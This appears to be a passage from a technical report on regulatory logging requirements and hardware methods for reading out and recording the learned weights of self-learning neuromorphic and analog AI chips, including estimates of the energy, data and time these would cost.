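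A note in the same draft could matter more. It explains that traceability under Article 12 means being able to reconstruct, from the logs, enough of how a system was functioning to verify that it operated "in conformity with the version placed on the market". This is hard to apply to a self-learning chip, whose weights are meant to change after sale. The phrase could refer to the learning rule and its planned limits, in which case performance records might be enough. It could also mean that the logs must show how far the chip has changed from its original state, which would come close to requiring a record of learning. The first reading fits Article 43(4) better. In any case, notes to definitions in standards normally explain terms rather than impose duties.

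The European draft from CEN is stricter about how long to keep logs. If an identified hazard could cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep the logs until somebody can identify the harm and attribute it. For a slow-learning medical device, that could be much longer than the Act's six-month minimum.

Neither standard was final in June 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that month that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and that prEN 18229-1 had entered its enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment. In November 2026, *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards body DIN, still listed the European version of ISO/IEC 24970 as a final draft. According to its listings, CEN plans to publish prEN 18229-1 on 30 May 2027 and the European version of ISO/IEC 24970 on 14 June 2027. If those dates hold, providers of stand-alone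 systems will have about six months to apply the standards before the duties begin.

### Robots and other machines

The European Union covers factory and service robots under a separate law, the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) sets health and safety requirements for the design of machines and applies from January 2027. According to a European Parliament summary, the products that an independent third party must assess include safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning.

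The Machinery Regulation goes further than Article 12 in one respect. For machines with self-evolving behaviour, Annex III requires software-based safety systems to be able to record data on their safety-related decisions, and that data must remain available for one year. A national authority can request it to check conformity. These records are more informative than error records alone, but they do not show the weights behind the decisions.

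Annex III also requires a log of interventions and of each version of safety software uploaded after sale, which must remain available for five years. This works well if behaviour changes only when somebody installs an update. A chip that rewrites its own weights can change its behaviour repeatedly without an update, so its software log could show a single version for the full five years.

The European Union's 2026 amendments require the Commission to add the AI Act's high-risk requirements, along with the duty to keep logs, to the Machinery Regulation in time for them to apply by 2 August 2028. The Commission could also specify a log of learning for self-evolving machines, but the amendments don't require it to.

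### Data access for owners

The EU's Data Act comes closer to requiring a readout port, but for the product's user. It gives users of connected products, such as cars, appliances and industrial machines, a right to the data those products generate. Manufacturers must design products placed on the market after 12 September 2026 to provide that access, and to provide it directly where this is relevant and technically feasible.

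Learned weights probably fall outside this right. The Act defines product data as data that comes from the use of the product and that the manufacturer designed to be retrievable. Weights that change in use arguably come from the use of the product, but on a sealed analog chip they are not designed to be retrievable. A manufacturer can therefore avoid the duty by building a sealed analog chip, which is also the hardest kind to inspect.

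The Act probably excludes the learned model that users can save from a chip such as Akida, but the point is open because the definitions do not mention model parameters. The preamble excludes information inferred or derived from raw data through additional investment, especially with complex proprietary algorithms. A manufacturer would have a good argument that weights are derived, since a learning algorithm produces them from sensor data. A user could reply that the learning happened automatically, on the user's own device and from their own activity, with no further investment by the manufacturer.

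### Recording activity while limiting interfaces

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for most products with digital elements, and its main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Two of these requirements are in tension for a self-learning chip.

One provision requires a product to record and monitor relevant internal activity, including access to data and changes to data, services or functions, and to let the user opt out. The other requires the manufacturer to limit "attack surfaces", the points where an attacker could get in, including external interfaces.

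Read literally, the recording clause could cover weight updates, because they are changes to data. But its purpose is to provide security information, so it would more naturally cover an outsider overwriting the weights than the chip's own routine learning. The opt-out also makes the clause poorly suited to accident investigation, since a device's owner could switch off the record that an investigator would later need.

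The clause on interfaces doesn't prohibit a readout port. Both requirements depend on the manufacturer's assessment of the product's risks, so a manufacturer could justify a well-protected port with a clear purpose. An open port that let anyone copy the weights would be hard to justify. Together, the requirements favour an internal log with restricted access over a general-purpose interface.

The Cyber Resilience Act does not cover medical devices, cars or aircraft, which have separate rules. Where it does apply, the European Union's amendments confirm that a high-risk system that meets the relevant conditions also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. A company deciding whether to fit a port to such a system would therefore look mainly to the Cyber Resilience Act.

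### The crash recorder as a working precedent

EU law already requires cars to have both a hardware log and a standard way to read it. Under the General Safety Regulation, every new car and van sold since July 2024 must have an event data recorder. It stores speed, braking, the vehicle's position and tilt, and the activation of safety systems from about five seconds before a collision until just after it. Drivers cannot switch the recorder off. National authorities can obtain anonymised data from it for accident research through a standardised interface.

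Requiring car recorders works because they store a short list of quantities in agreed units, so an investigator can interpret a speed of 80 km/h from any manufacturer's car. But they have the same limit as robot recorders. A few seconds of data would show that a self-learning braking system had reacted late, without showing how it had learned to react that way.

### The United States

The United States has no general federal counterpart to Article 12, but its Part 563 rules set minimum standards for crash recorders that carmakers choose to install. The basic set of data includes speed, braking, throttle position, seat-belt use and airbag timing. A rule issued in December 2024 extends the pre-crash record from 5 seconds at two samples a second to 20 seconds at ten samples a second. Carmakers must also ensure that a tool for reading the data is commercially available. An inspection rule for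 self-learning chips would need a similar provision, because a port is of little use to an inspector without equipment to read it.

California law comes closer to the proposal for self-learning chips, because it makes built-in recording a condition of deployment. Before a manufacturer can put autonomous vehicles on public roads for general use, it must certify that they have a separate mechanism for storing sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. The data must be read-only, and the manufacturer must keep it for three years. But the requirement covers what the vehicle sensed, so a manufacturer could comply even if the record showed nothing about what the vehicle had learned.

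### Requirements compared

| Rule | What must be recorded or disclosed | Weight snapshot required? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | Events relevant to risk, substantial modification and monitoring; providers keep logs under their control for at least six months | No |
| AI Act, Article 11 and Annex IV | Description of the design, tests and planned changes | No |
| AI Act, Article 15 | No specific record; developers must limit harmful feedback loops | No |
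| AI Act, Article 43(4) | Planned learning, described in advance in the technical documentation | No |
| AI Act, Annex VII, point 4.5 | Access to the trained model for some assessors, as a last resort | No, but assessors may request parameters |
| ISO/IEC 24970 (draft) | Events chosen by risk, errors and their context | No; "model state" is optional |
| prEN 18229-1 (draft) | Changes of state chosen by hazard analysis | Weights are not among its general examples |
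| Machinery Regulation | Safety-related decisions for one year; interventions and safety-software versions for five | No |
| Data Act | Access for users to data designed to be retrievable | No; weights are probably excluded |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Security-related internal activity, with a user opt-out | No |
| EU event data recorders | Speed, braking and safety systems around a collision | No |
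| US Part 563 | Similar crash data, if the car has a recorder | No |
| California autonomous vehicle law | Sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision, preserved for three years | No |

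## How can the learned state be read out of real chips?

Engineers can copy the learned weights of a digital self-learning chip much as they would copy any other data in memory. On an analog chip they have to measure voltages, currents or conductances, and existing research chips expose only a few of these at a time. Designers added the readout circuits on these chips for debugging and calibration, but the circuits also suggest what a readout rule could require.

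### What a complete snapshot contains

The weights can be the smaller part of the data an inspector needs. *DYNAP-SE2* (Richter, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a mixed-signal research chip with 1,024 analog neurons and 64 synapses per neuron. Each synapse has a 4-bit weight and an 11-bit tag that determines which spikes it responds to. Each neuron has four 23-bit routing entries that determine where its spikes go. These figures imply about 33 kilobytes of weights and 102 kilobytes of tags and routing entries. Without the tags and routing entries, an inspector could not tell which neurons the weights connect.

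| Part of the state | What it is | How long it lasts | Needed to resume the computation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Learned connection strengths | Until overwritten; analog values also drift | Yes |
| Wiring tables | Which synapses each neuron's spikes reach | Until overwritten | Yes |
| Thresholds and other settings | Values that control when neurons fire and how fast they learn | Until changed | Yes |
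| Programs | Code for the neurons and the learning rule, on chips that have it | Until replaced | Yes |
| Calibration data | Corrections for one chip's mismatch | Until the circuits change | Yes, on analog chips |
| Auxiliary arrays | Weight changes that the chip has collected but not fully applied | Until transferred or overwritten | Yes, if the chip is to go on learning in the same way |
| Learning traces | Fading records of recent spikes | Milliseconds to seconds | Only for an exact continuation |
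| Neuron voltages | Input that a neuron has accumulated | Microseconds to hundreds of milliseconds | Only for an exact continuation |

Traces and voltages decay on their own. *TEXEL* (Greatorex, Richter and colleagues, 2024) describes learning circuits with three traces, which change over roughly 10 milliseconds, 100 milliseconds and 1 second. If these are exponential time constants, a trace falls to about 1% of its starting value after 4.6 of them, so even the slowest is practically gone five seconds after the last spike. An engineer who stops the input and waits that long needs to save only the lasting parts of the state to resume almost the same computation later. But an accident investigator can't recover the traces and voltages from the moment of the accident unless a log captured them.

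Digital chips are easier to pause for readout because they calculate the decay of a trace at each time step. A chip that stops between two steps keeps its traces for as long as it has power.

### Loihi 2: copying digital memory

Intel's Loihi 2 has 120 small processing cores. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that each core has its own memory and can simulate up to 8,192 neurons. Weights have at most 8 bits, although a programmer can combine several 8-bit synapses to get higher precision. Since the values are exact numbers, an inspector could check whether two copies match by comparing their hashes.

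The cores work independently within a time step, but all of them must finish the step before any can begin the next. Pausing the chip between steps would be a good way to take a snapshot, because every weight, trace and neuron value in the copy would belong to the same instant.

A raw copy of the memory would still be hard to interpret. *A Compute and Communication Runtime Model for Loihi 2* (Timcheck, Pierro and Shrestha, 2026) explains that the chip can store a table of weights densely, with every zero included, or sparsely, with only the non-zero weights. A weight can be as short as one bit. The same bytes could therefore decode into quite different networks. Each neuron also runs a small program that the user can write, so two chips with identical weights but different neuron programs would behave differently. A useful export would have to include the storage format and the neuron programs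 along with the memory.

Loihi 2 already keeps a simple log. Each core counts operations such as multiplications by a weight, reads from weight memory and neuron updates. Engineers can read the totals after a run, and Timcheck and colleagues use them to predict how long a program will take. An inspector could use the counts to check how much work a chip had done, but not what it had learned.

### BrainScaleS-2: exact weights and fleeting voltages

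BrainScaleS-2, the Heidelberg platform that can log whole learning processes, combines 131,072 digital weights with 512 analog neurons. At 6 bits each, the weights take up 96 kibibytes. The chip's two built-in processors have only 16 kibibytes of memory each, too little even together to store one full copy of the weights, so logging requires the attached memory chip.

Readout is already part of how this chip learns. Each synapse contains an analog sensor that measures how closely the spikes of the sending and receiving neurons follow one another. Converters turn the sensor values into numbers, one row of synapses at a time, and the processors use them to calculate new weights. A log that included the sensor values could show why a weight changed as well as by how much.

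An inspector would also need to know which circuits on the chip correspond to which parts of the network. *A Scalable Approach to Modeling on Accelerated Neuromorphic Hardware* explains that software assigns the network's neurons to physical circuits, and that a weight that can be positive or negative takes up two physical synapses. After training, the software has to use its record of these assignments to translate the physical weights back into the network's weights.

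The neurons' state is harder to capture. They run about 1,000 times faster than biological neurons, so a process that takes 10 milliseconds in a brain takes 10 microseconds on the chip. Converters can sample the neurons' voltages, but engineers can't pause the neurons or make them repeat a run exactly. Even with a perfect copy of the weights and a complete log of the inputs, an investigator could replay what happened only approximately.

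The snapshot should also include calibration data. Calibration software changes a setting, measures how the circuit responds and repeats this until the circuit behaves as intended. It can then save the results to a file. Without this file, an inspector would know the settings but not the behaviour the engineers intended them to produce.

### TEXEL: three ways to observe a synapse

TEXEL is a mixed-signal chip with 180 neurons and 9,720 synapses that learn. In each of these synapses, the learning circuit raises or lowers the voltage on a capacitor. A second circuit slowly pulls that voltage towards one of two end points, so over the long term each weight is a single bit, high or low. Engineers can read all 9,720 bits (1,215 bytes) after learning and can also write a chosen pattern back to the chip.

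During learning, these bits leave a lot out. Two synapses may both read as "high" when one is firmly at the top of its range and the other is so close to the threshold that the next few spikes could flip it. Greatorex and colleagues provide three ways to observe such details:

- **Analog outputs** carry a selected voltage to a connector, where an engineer can measure it with an oscilloscope. The voltage can be a synapse's weight or a neuron's membrane voltage (the input it has accumulated towards its next spike).
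- **Digital pins** give yes-or-no information, such as whether a selected weight is high or a trace has crossed its threshold.
- **Spiking converters** turn a small current into a train of pulses. A copy of the current charges a capacitor until its voltage reaches a threshold, and then the circuit emits a pulse and resets. A larger current produces faster pulses, so a microcontroller can estimate the current from the time between them.

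The spiking converters can read 49,682 different currents, but only 24 at once. Reading them all would take at least 2,071 rounds, and the fastest traces would change during that time, so the readings would not form a snapshot of a single moment. Converters on the chip's two cores also respond to the same current with different pulse rates. Engineers can correct for this mismatch by feeding in a known current first.

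TEXEL also has contacts for two memristors in every learning synapse, although the designers had not yet fitted any. When a spike arrived, a circuit would compare the currents through the two devices and pass a signal on only if the "positive" device conducted better. A digital pin would output the stored state, but it would not show whether the two conductances had drifted close together, making the bit less reliable. To check for this drift, an engineer would have to measure the devices themselves, which TEXEL allows through external access to their terminals. A commercial chip might well omit this access, because the flexible circuits take up a lot of area and Greatorex and colleagues want later versions to be denser.

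### DYNAP-SE2 and BrainScaleS-1: a few neurons at a time

On DYNAP-SE2, the user can select one neuron to monitor in each of the four cores. The selected neuron's membrane voltage appears on an external pin, and 64 spiking converters report other signals, such as its adaptation current. Richter and colleagues attribute this limit to the difficulty of accessing thousands of analog values at once, whereas thousands of neurons can take turns sending spikes over one digital channel. The accompanying software keeps only the latest converter readings, so a user who wants a log has to save them continuously.

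DYNAP-SE2 has no way to read back its weights and wiring tables, even though they are digital. Instead, software on the host computer records everything it writes to the chip. This works because the weights change only when the software changes them. But the chip also has circuits that adjust each neuron's sensitivity according to its recent activity, and the record does not include those adjustments. On a chip with learning synapses, such a record would be out of date as soon as the chip changed a weight. An inspector should therefore ask whether an exported file came from the chip or from the software's record.

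*From Clean Room to Machine Room* (Schmidt, Montes and colleagues, 2023) describes a much larger system in which an even smaller share of the neurons can be read at once. BrainScaleS-1 uses a whole silicon wafer with 384 chips, each containing 512 analog neurons. Every neuron can connect to one of two outputs on its chip, but groups of eight chips share the same two outputs, which leaves 96 channels for the wafer. Twelve converters switch between those channels, so an engineer can record 12 of the 196,608 membrane voltages at once, or one in 16,384.

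The wafer stores its 4-bit weights in digital memory, but each chip also stores 12,384 analog settings as electric charge on isolated transistor gates. Writing the same setting twice gives slightly different results, so the neurons would behave a little differently after engineers restored a saved snapshot, even on the wafer it came from.

### Reading a memristor array one column at a time

In a memristor array, the devices sit where column wires cross row wires. Le Gallo, Lammie and colleagues (2024), in *Using the IBM Analog In-Memory Hardware Acceleration Kit for Neural Network Training*, explain how such an array computes: the controller applies the inputs as voltages on one set of wires and measures the resulting currents on the other. The same circuits can read the weights if the controller applies a voltage to only one wire. Suppose that it drives the columns and measures the rows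 (some designs do the reverse):

1. The controller holds back any learning pulses, so that no weight changes during the read.
2. It applies a small voltage, say 0.2 volts, to one column and keeps all the other columns at zero.
3. Each device in the chosen column passes a current equal to its conductance times the voltage. A device of 10 microsiemens passes 2 microamperes, and one of 25 microsiemens passes 5.
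4. Each current flows out along its own row. The devices in the other columns have no voltage across them and ideally add nothing, so the current in each row comes from a single device.
5. If each weight uses a pair of devices, a circuit subtracts the current of the second device from that of the first.
6. A converter turns each row's result into a number. The controller stores the numbers and moves to the next column.

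To read one column, the controller in effect multiplies the weight matrix by a vector that has a 1 in that column's position and 0 everywhere else. An array with 256 columns needs 256 of these reads.

The subtraction in step 5 hides the two conductances, which also affect how the weight will respond to the next learning pulse. A complete snapshot would require a switch that lets the controller measure each device separately.

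The wires also distort the result. Le Gallo and colleagues report that large currents reduce the voltage that reaches the devices, and that stray currents flow through neighbouring devices. In normal use many columns are active together, so the currents are larger and more voltage is lost along the wires than when the controller reads one column alone. A device's weight in use may therefore differ slightly from the one an inspector measures.

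### Tiki-Taka: a training method that already reads columns

Some analog chips would need column reads in order to learn at all. Gokmen and Haensch (2019), in *Algorithm for Training Neural Networks on Resistive Device Arrays*, propose a method called Tiki-Taka for devices that respond unequally to upward and downward pulses. With ordinary training, this imbalance keeps pulling the weights away from their best values. Tiki-Taka splits each weight matrix W between two arrays:

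W = γA + C

Here A is an auxiliary array that collects recent changes, C is the main array, which learns slowly, and γ sets how much A contributes to the network's output. After a fixed number of training examples, the controller reads one column of A as just described and uses the result to update the same column of C. The next time, it does the same for the following column.

Gokmen and Haensch tested Tiki-Taka in simulation on recognizing handwritten digits. Ordinary training on unbalanced devices gave an error rate of about 15%, while Tiki-Taka gave about 2%, which matched training with precise digital arithmetic. The controller read one column per image, so it took 785 images to read every column of the largest array.

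A chip that learned this way would already have most of what a readout port needs: circuits to drive single columns, converters to measure the rows, and a controller to step through the array. C takes part in the network's ordinary calculations, so it must also have input circuits and a route to a converter, and the controller could read it the same way. The main addition would be a connection to the outside, because training uses each column of A only to update C and does not require keeping a copy. Gokmen and Haensch did not build a chip, so this is an inference about what the hardware would need.

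The method also shows why a snapshot should include auxiliary arrays. If γ is 0, A does not affect the network's current outputs but still determines how C will change. An inspector who saved only C could therefore reproduce the chip's current behavior but not how it would learn from then on. Le Gallo and colleagues describe a later version of Tiki-Taka with a third, digital matrix that smooths the changes passed from A to the main array. They also describe a different method that adds up small changes in digital memory and adjusts a device only when the total is large enough. In both cases, a readout of the analog arrays alone would miss changes that the chip had not yet applied.

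In *In-memory Training on Analog Devices with Limited Conductance States*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) spread each weight over even more arrays to train networks on devices that can hold only a few distinct values. The first array holds a rough weight, and each further array holds a finer correction, which the circuit scales down by another factor of γ. Suppose γ is 0.25 and three arrays hold 0.5, −0.25 and 0.75 for the same connection. The weight is then 0.5 − 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.0625 × 0.75, or about 0.484. In simulations with four-level devices on CIFAR-100, a standard set of images in 100 classes, six arrays reached 68% accuracy, compared with about 10% for the original Tiki-Taka.

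Designers of such a chip would have to decide where to attach the port. Li and colleagues' circuit adds the outputs of all the arrays to produce each result. A port placed after this addition would show the combined weight of 0.484 but not the three values that make it up, and a chip with the same combined weight but different values might learn differently from then on.

### Noise, drift and reads that change the device

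A readout path that is good enough for learning may be too noisy for inspection. Gokmen and Haensch's simulation assumed random noise with a standard deviation of 0.06 on every output, for typical weights between −0.6 and 0.6. The smallest learning step was about 0.001, so the noise in a single read was about 60 times as large as the change an inspector might be looking for. Training tolerates this noise because the errors largely cancel out over many updates. If the errors were independent, an inspector would have to average about 3,600 (60²) reads of each column to reduce the noise to the size of one learning step.

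The converter was also coarse, with 9 bits, or 512 levels, for outputs from −12 to 12. If the levels covered that range evenly, each was about 0.047 wide, and a single read could distinguish only about 25 weight values. The range had to be wide because normal operation sums the currents of hundreds of devices, whereas a column read measures one device per row. Designers could improve readout considerably by giving the converter a second, more sensitive range.

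Averaging does not correct for drift. Le Gallo and colleagues regard phase-change memory as arguably the most mature resistive technology, but its conductance drifts. Engineers commonly model this drift with a power law, G(t) = G(t₀)(t/t₀)^(−ν), where G is conductance, t is the time since the last write and t₀ is a reference time. With an illustrative exponent ν of 0.05, conductance falls by about 11% for every tenfold increase in t.

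A chip that learns writes to its devices at different times. Over the next day, a device written a minute ago would lose about 30% of its present conductance, and one written yesterday about 3%, without any learning. An inspector who compared two daily snapshots could easily mistake these uneven losses for learning. A log of when the controller wrote to each device would help the inspector tell them apart.

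Reading can also alter a device. Greatorex and colleagues note that many memristors use the same terminals for reading and writing, so a read pulse acts as a weak write pulse. Designers limit this "read disturbance" by keeping the read voltage well below the voltage that switches the device. The hafnium-oxide memristors considered for TEXEL switched at 1.5 to 3.5 volts, depending on the type and switching direction, so a read at 0.2 volts would leave a wide margin. Even with that margin, thousands of read pulses might have a cumulative effect, and TEXEL had no memristors on which to measure it.

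Inspection would probably add little to the disturbance from normal use, because every calculation also applies read voltages. A device that processes one input a second receives up to 86,400 read pulses a day, and one very careful snapshot, with 3,600 reads of each column, would add about 4%. The added disturbance would be proportionally much larger if the device were a sensor that wakes only a few times a day, or if the inspection used stronger or longer pulses. A readout rule could require the manufacturer to measure how far the weights move after a stated number of inspection reads.

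Reads and learning pulses may also collide. TEXEL has a small control circuit in each learning synapse to handle this. If a read and a write arrive together, the circuit completes the read and then carries out the write. For a snapshot of a whole array, a controller would have to hold back writes for much longer. Otherwise, the first and last columns would be read at different stages of learning.

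### What standard test ports can reach

Many digital chips already have a port that gives access to their internal circuits. The most common standard is IEEE 1149.1, usually called JTAG after the group that developed it. It uses four or five pins. A tester shifts data into the chip one bit at a time through a chain of storage cells, and shifts the cells' contents out the same way. JTAG was designed mainly for finding faults in chips and circuit boards, and it reaches a chip's internal memory only if the designer has connected that memory to it.

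Schmidt and colleagues tested two BrainScaleS-1 wafers by touching each chip with fine needles, switching on the power, checking for short circuits and then testing all the digital memory cells through JTAG. Of the 448 chips tested on each wafer, 93% had no digital errors. The chips store their weights in digital memory, so an inspector could in principle read them through the same kind of access. But Schmidt and colleagues point out that the memory cells cover only a fraction of the silicon, which consists mostly of analog circuits. The test could not show whether the neurons worked, and a digital readout would not capture their voltages.

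A related standard for mixed-signal chips, IEEE 1149.4, adds two analog pins and an internal analog bus. An outside instrument can use them to apply or measure a voltage or current at a selected point. This works for checking a few reference voltages, but thousands of analog values have to be read in turn over a few wires, which is the same bottleneck as with the monitoring pins on DYNAP-SE2.

For a memristor array, measuring on the chip and sending out only numbers would make more sense. A digital test port could start a column read, wait for the chip's converters to finish and collect the results. Another standard, IEEE 1687, covers this kind of access to measuring circuits inside a chip. But a port that engineers used in the factory may not work in the finished product, because manufacturers often disable test ports before sale to keep attackers out.

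## What does readout cost in energy, chip area and time?

An occasional snapshot uses very little energy, even on a large analog chip. Sending the data elsewhere can take far longer than measuring it, and a small device cannot keep a continuous record of every weight. For many manufacturers, designing and certifying the readout path would probably be the bigger expense.

### Why converters take up so much of an analog chip

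Every result from an analog array must be converted to a digital number before digital circuits can use it. Many chips with analog arrays use a successive-approximation converter, which finds the number by repeatedly halving the range in which it could lie, so an 8-bit result takes eight comparisons.

*SimSkip* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that converters account for 58% of the power and 31% of the area of each tile in ISAAC, an analog accelerator design whose layout many later designers adopted. A tile is a block of arrays with its supporting circuits. *Compute SNR-Optimal Analog-to-Digital Converters for Analog In-Memory Computing* (Kavishwar and Shanbhag, 2025) puts the converters' share of total energy at up to 60% in state-of-the-art chips. Their share of area varies more. *CADC* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2025) simulates a design that builds its converters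 partly from memory cells. They occupy 14.9% of the area, compared with 21.7% and 57% in two earlier designs.

These percentages describe converters that the chip needs anyway, so they don't measure the overhead of a readout rule. A port that shares those converters adds no new ones. The percentages are why designers make converters as coarse as they can.

Many analog chips could also export their weights without a converter. Rojkov, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Energy Bounds of Analog Compute-in-Memory with Local Normalization*, observe that practical designs mostly use SRAM, an ordinary type of digital memory. These chips add up their results in analog form but store the weights as bits, which a controller could copy like any other data. The energy, area and time a converter needs matter for inspection mainly when the weights themselves are analog, as in a memristor array.

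### What an extra bit of precision costs

Each extra bit doubles the number of levels a converter can distinguish. According to Rojkov and colleagues, each extra bit roughly doubles the power required at first, then quadruples it once thermal noise (random electrical fluctuation caused by heat) becomes the limit. Halving that noise requires a capacitor four times as large, which takes four times as much energy to charge. Averaging four readings also halves the random error, which gains one bit for four times the energy.

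The quadrupling doesn't apply from the start. Rojkov and colleagues model a converter's energy as

E ∝ N + γ4^N,

where N is the effective number of bits and γ is about 10/4¹⁰, which makes the two terms equal at 10 bits. At 8 bits the terms are 8 and 0.6, and at 12 bits they are 12 and 160. By this model, a 12-bit reading costs about 20 times as much as an 8-bit one. If the energy instead doubled with each bit up to 10 and quadrupled after that, the factor would be 64. Quadrupling from 8 bits onward would give 256, so the usual rule of thumb can greatly overstate the cost of a moderate improvement.

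### Why inspection may need finer readings than computation

Neural networks tolerate imprecise arithmetic, so designers can save energy by using lower-resolution converters. *Memristor Technologies for Dynamic Vision Sensors* (Sadoun, Farsa and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that cuts converter resolution from 7 bits to 3, using about 32 times less energy and losing less than 0.24% in accuracy.

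Liu and colleagues instead save energy with a converter that reuses the upper bits of one result for a neighbouring result when the two look similar. They simulated this shortcut in three layers of an image-recognition network and trained the network to tolerate the errors. Accuracy fell from 78.4% to 77.2%, and estimated converter energy fell by 27%. But the reused bits can make a reading wrong by up to 38 millivolts, or about eight steps of their 8-bit converter. An inspector could mistake such an error for a change caused by learning, so such a chip would need a way to turn the shortcut off during readout.

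A converter with enough range for a whole column can also be too coarse to read a single memristor. Sadoun and colleagues consider a column of 256 memristors, each with 32 levels (5 bits). The column's sum can take about 32 × 256 = 8,192 values, so a converter needs 13 bits to resolve it fully. If the designer uses 8 bits over the same range, each step covers 32 units, the whole range of a single device. An inspector who measured one memristor with that converter would learn almost nothing about its level, unless the converter also had a more sensitive range.

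Some inspections would need more than 8 bits even then. Sadoun and colleagues cite memristors with 2,048 levels, which take 11 bits to tell apart. In the Tiki-Taka simulation, typical weights spanned about 1,200 of the smallest learning steps, so detecting a single step would also take 11 bits.

A chip could reserve this precision for inspections. Chen, Stouraiti and Verma (2026), in *SMART-AIMC*, work with converters that switch between a high-resolution mode and a cheaper low-resolution one. A successive-approximation converter can do this by stopping after fewer comparisons. Chen and colleagues want to spend the extra precision on the most sensitive parts of a language model, but an inspection mode could use the same mechanism. The designer would still have to build the converter for its finest setting, and the additional circuits would take up area all the time. (Two of the three authors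 are affiliated with EnCharge AI, a company that develops analog AI chips.)

A readout rule would therefore require much less energy if it set the precision only of readings taken for inspection. In ISAAC, just doubling the energy of every analog-to-digital conversion during normal work would raise a tile's power by 58%.

### A worked example with one billion synapses

The following estimate is an original calculation, not a published measurement. It assumes a chip with one billion analog synapses, each read once at 8 bits, and uses the 1.929 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per conversion that Liu and colleagues take from a computer model.

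- **Conversion energy:** 10⁹ × 1.929 picojoules is about 1.9 millijoules. For scale, *Benchmarking the Energy Cost of Assurance in Neuromorphic Edge Robotics* measured 48.2 microjoules for one inference on BrainChip's much smaller AKD1000, so the snapshot would use as much energy as 40 of those.
- **Data:** one byte per synapse makes 1 gigabyte.
- **Transfer time:** 8 billion bits over a link of 1 megabit per second take 8,000 seconds, or about 2 hours and 13 minutes.
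- **Continuous recording:** 1,000 full readings a second would take about 1.9 watts for conversion alone and produce 1 terabyte of data every second.

Liu and colleagues' energy estimate excludes the current through the array and the circuits that control the converters and route the data. A 10-microsiemens memristor at 0.2 volts uses 0.4 microwatts. A 100-nanosecond read would therefore add 0.04 picojoules, but a 10-microsecond read would add 4 picojoules, twice the energy of the conversion.

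Reading also interrupts the chip's work. If the chip had 1,000 converters, each making 10 million conversions a second, one snapshot would occupy the arrays for a tenth of a second. A robot could probably take the snapshot while it was idle. Taking 1,000 snapshots a second would require at least 100 times as many converters, and the arrays would have no time for computing.

The chip also needs a gigabyte of spare memory to hold the copy. Without it, the chip would have to stop learning for the whole two-hour transfer or send weights recorded at different moments.

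For a battery-powered device, sending the data may use far more energy than reading it. A radio that drew 10 milliwatts for 8,000 seconds would use 80 joules, about 40,000 times the conversion energy. A cable would avoid most of this energy use, but someone would need physical access to the device.

Greater precision takes considerably more energy. At 12 bits, the factors of 20 and 64 give a conversion energy of roughly 0.04 to 0.12 joules. Averaging 3,600 reads of every synapse, the number needed to see a single learning step through the noise in the Tiki-Taka simulation, would take about 7 joules and six minutes. That would still be practical for a yearly inspection or after an accident, but not every minute.

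### Snapshots, event logs and continuous traces

The resources an event log needs depend on how often the chip learns, not on how many synapses it has. Suppose each entry takes 8 bytes: 30 bits to identify one synapse among a billion, 8 bits for its new weight and 26 bits for the time. The table applies this entry size to the same chip. A link of 1 megabit per second can carry at most 10.8 gigabytes a day.

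| Type of record | Data per day | Share of the link's daily capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Count of weight updates, saved every minute | 12 kilobytes | Almost none |
| Log of 1,000 updates a second | 0.7 gigabytes | 6% |
| One full snapshot a day | 1 gigabyte | 9% |
| One full snapshot an hour | 24 gigabytes | 222% |
| Log of 1 million updates a second | 691 gigabytes | 6,400% |
| Continuous trace, 1,000 full copies a second | 86 million gigabytes | 8 million times the capacity |

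A log takes less storage space than a daily snapshot only if the chip makes fewer than about 1,450 updates a second, but it also records when each weight changed. On an analog chip, logging would also require the controller to read each device after changing it. At 1,000 updates a second, the analog-to-digital conversions for these extra reads would use about 2 nanowatts.

Sending only the weights that have changed since the last snapshot can also save space. If 1% of them changed and each took 5 bytes (4 for its position and 1 for its value), the file would be 50 megabytes and take under seven minutes to transfer. If more than a fifth of the weights had changed, a full copy would be smaller. Sending only the changes works best on digital chips, since drift can alter almost every reading on an analog one.

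The running figure that Kashif and colleagues propose for recent weight changes is cheaper still. They point out that many neuromorphic chips can raise a one-bit flag when a learning rule updates a synapse, and they define the figure as a weight-change ratio:

WTR = (weights modified in a time window) / (all weights).

A low, steady ratio indicates a mostly frozen model. A sudden rise could mean the chip is adapting to new conditions or that someone is tampering with it. An operator could then restrict the chip.

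To compute the ratio, the chip has to record which synapses it has already counted, because a simple counter would count a synapse twice if it changed twice. At one bit per synapse, this record takes 125 megabytes for a billion synapses, an eighth of the memory that 8-bit weights occupy. A plain count of updates needs only a few bytes and would still reveal a sudden burst of learning.

Ordinary processors have long produced continuous traces. *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (Sánchez, Schneider and colleagues, 2018) describes chips with a special unit that observes the processor's internal state, compresses the data and sends it out through a trace port. The port produces too much data for engineers to store complete recordings of arbitrary length. Analysing a recording usually takes several orders of magnitude longer than producing it.

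Sánchez and colleagues' remedy is to filter the data as it appears. One design monitors the chip's internal bus (the shared wiring between its parts), compares the traffic with a list of events of interest, and sends out only the matching events and their times. This would be harder on a self-learning chip that updates its weights inside the memory array, because those updates may never cross a bus. The designer would need to build the filter into the learning circuits.

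### What monitoring has cost on real chips

Few measurements have been published, and most of those for neuromorphic chips combine readout with other tasks. *Robust and efficient enriched representation with intrinsic neuronal heterogeneity* (2024) reports that reading out spikes and logging power "significantly slowed down" runs on both Loihi 2 and SpiNNaker2, a digital neuromorphic chip with 152 small processors. The researchers limited each run to 100 time steps, partly because neither chip had enough memory for longer recordings. They didn't separate the delays caused by spike readout and power logging.

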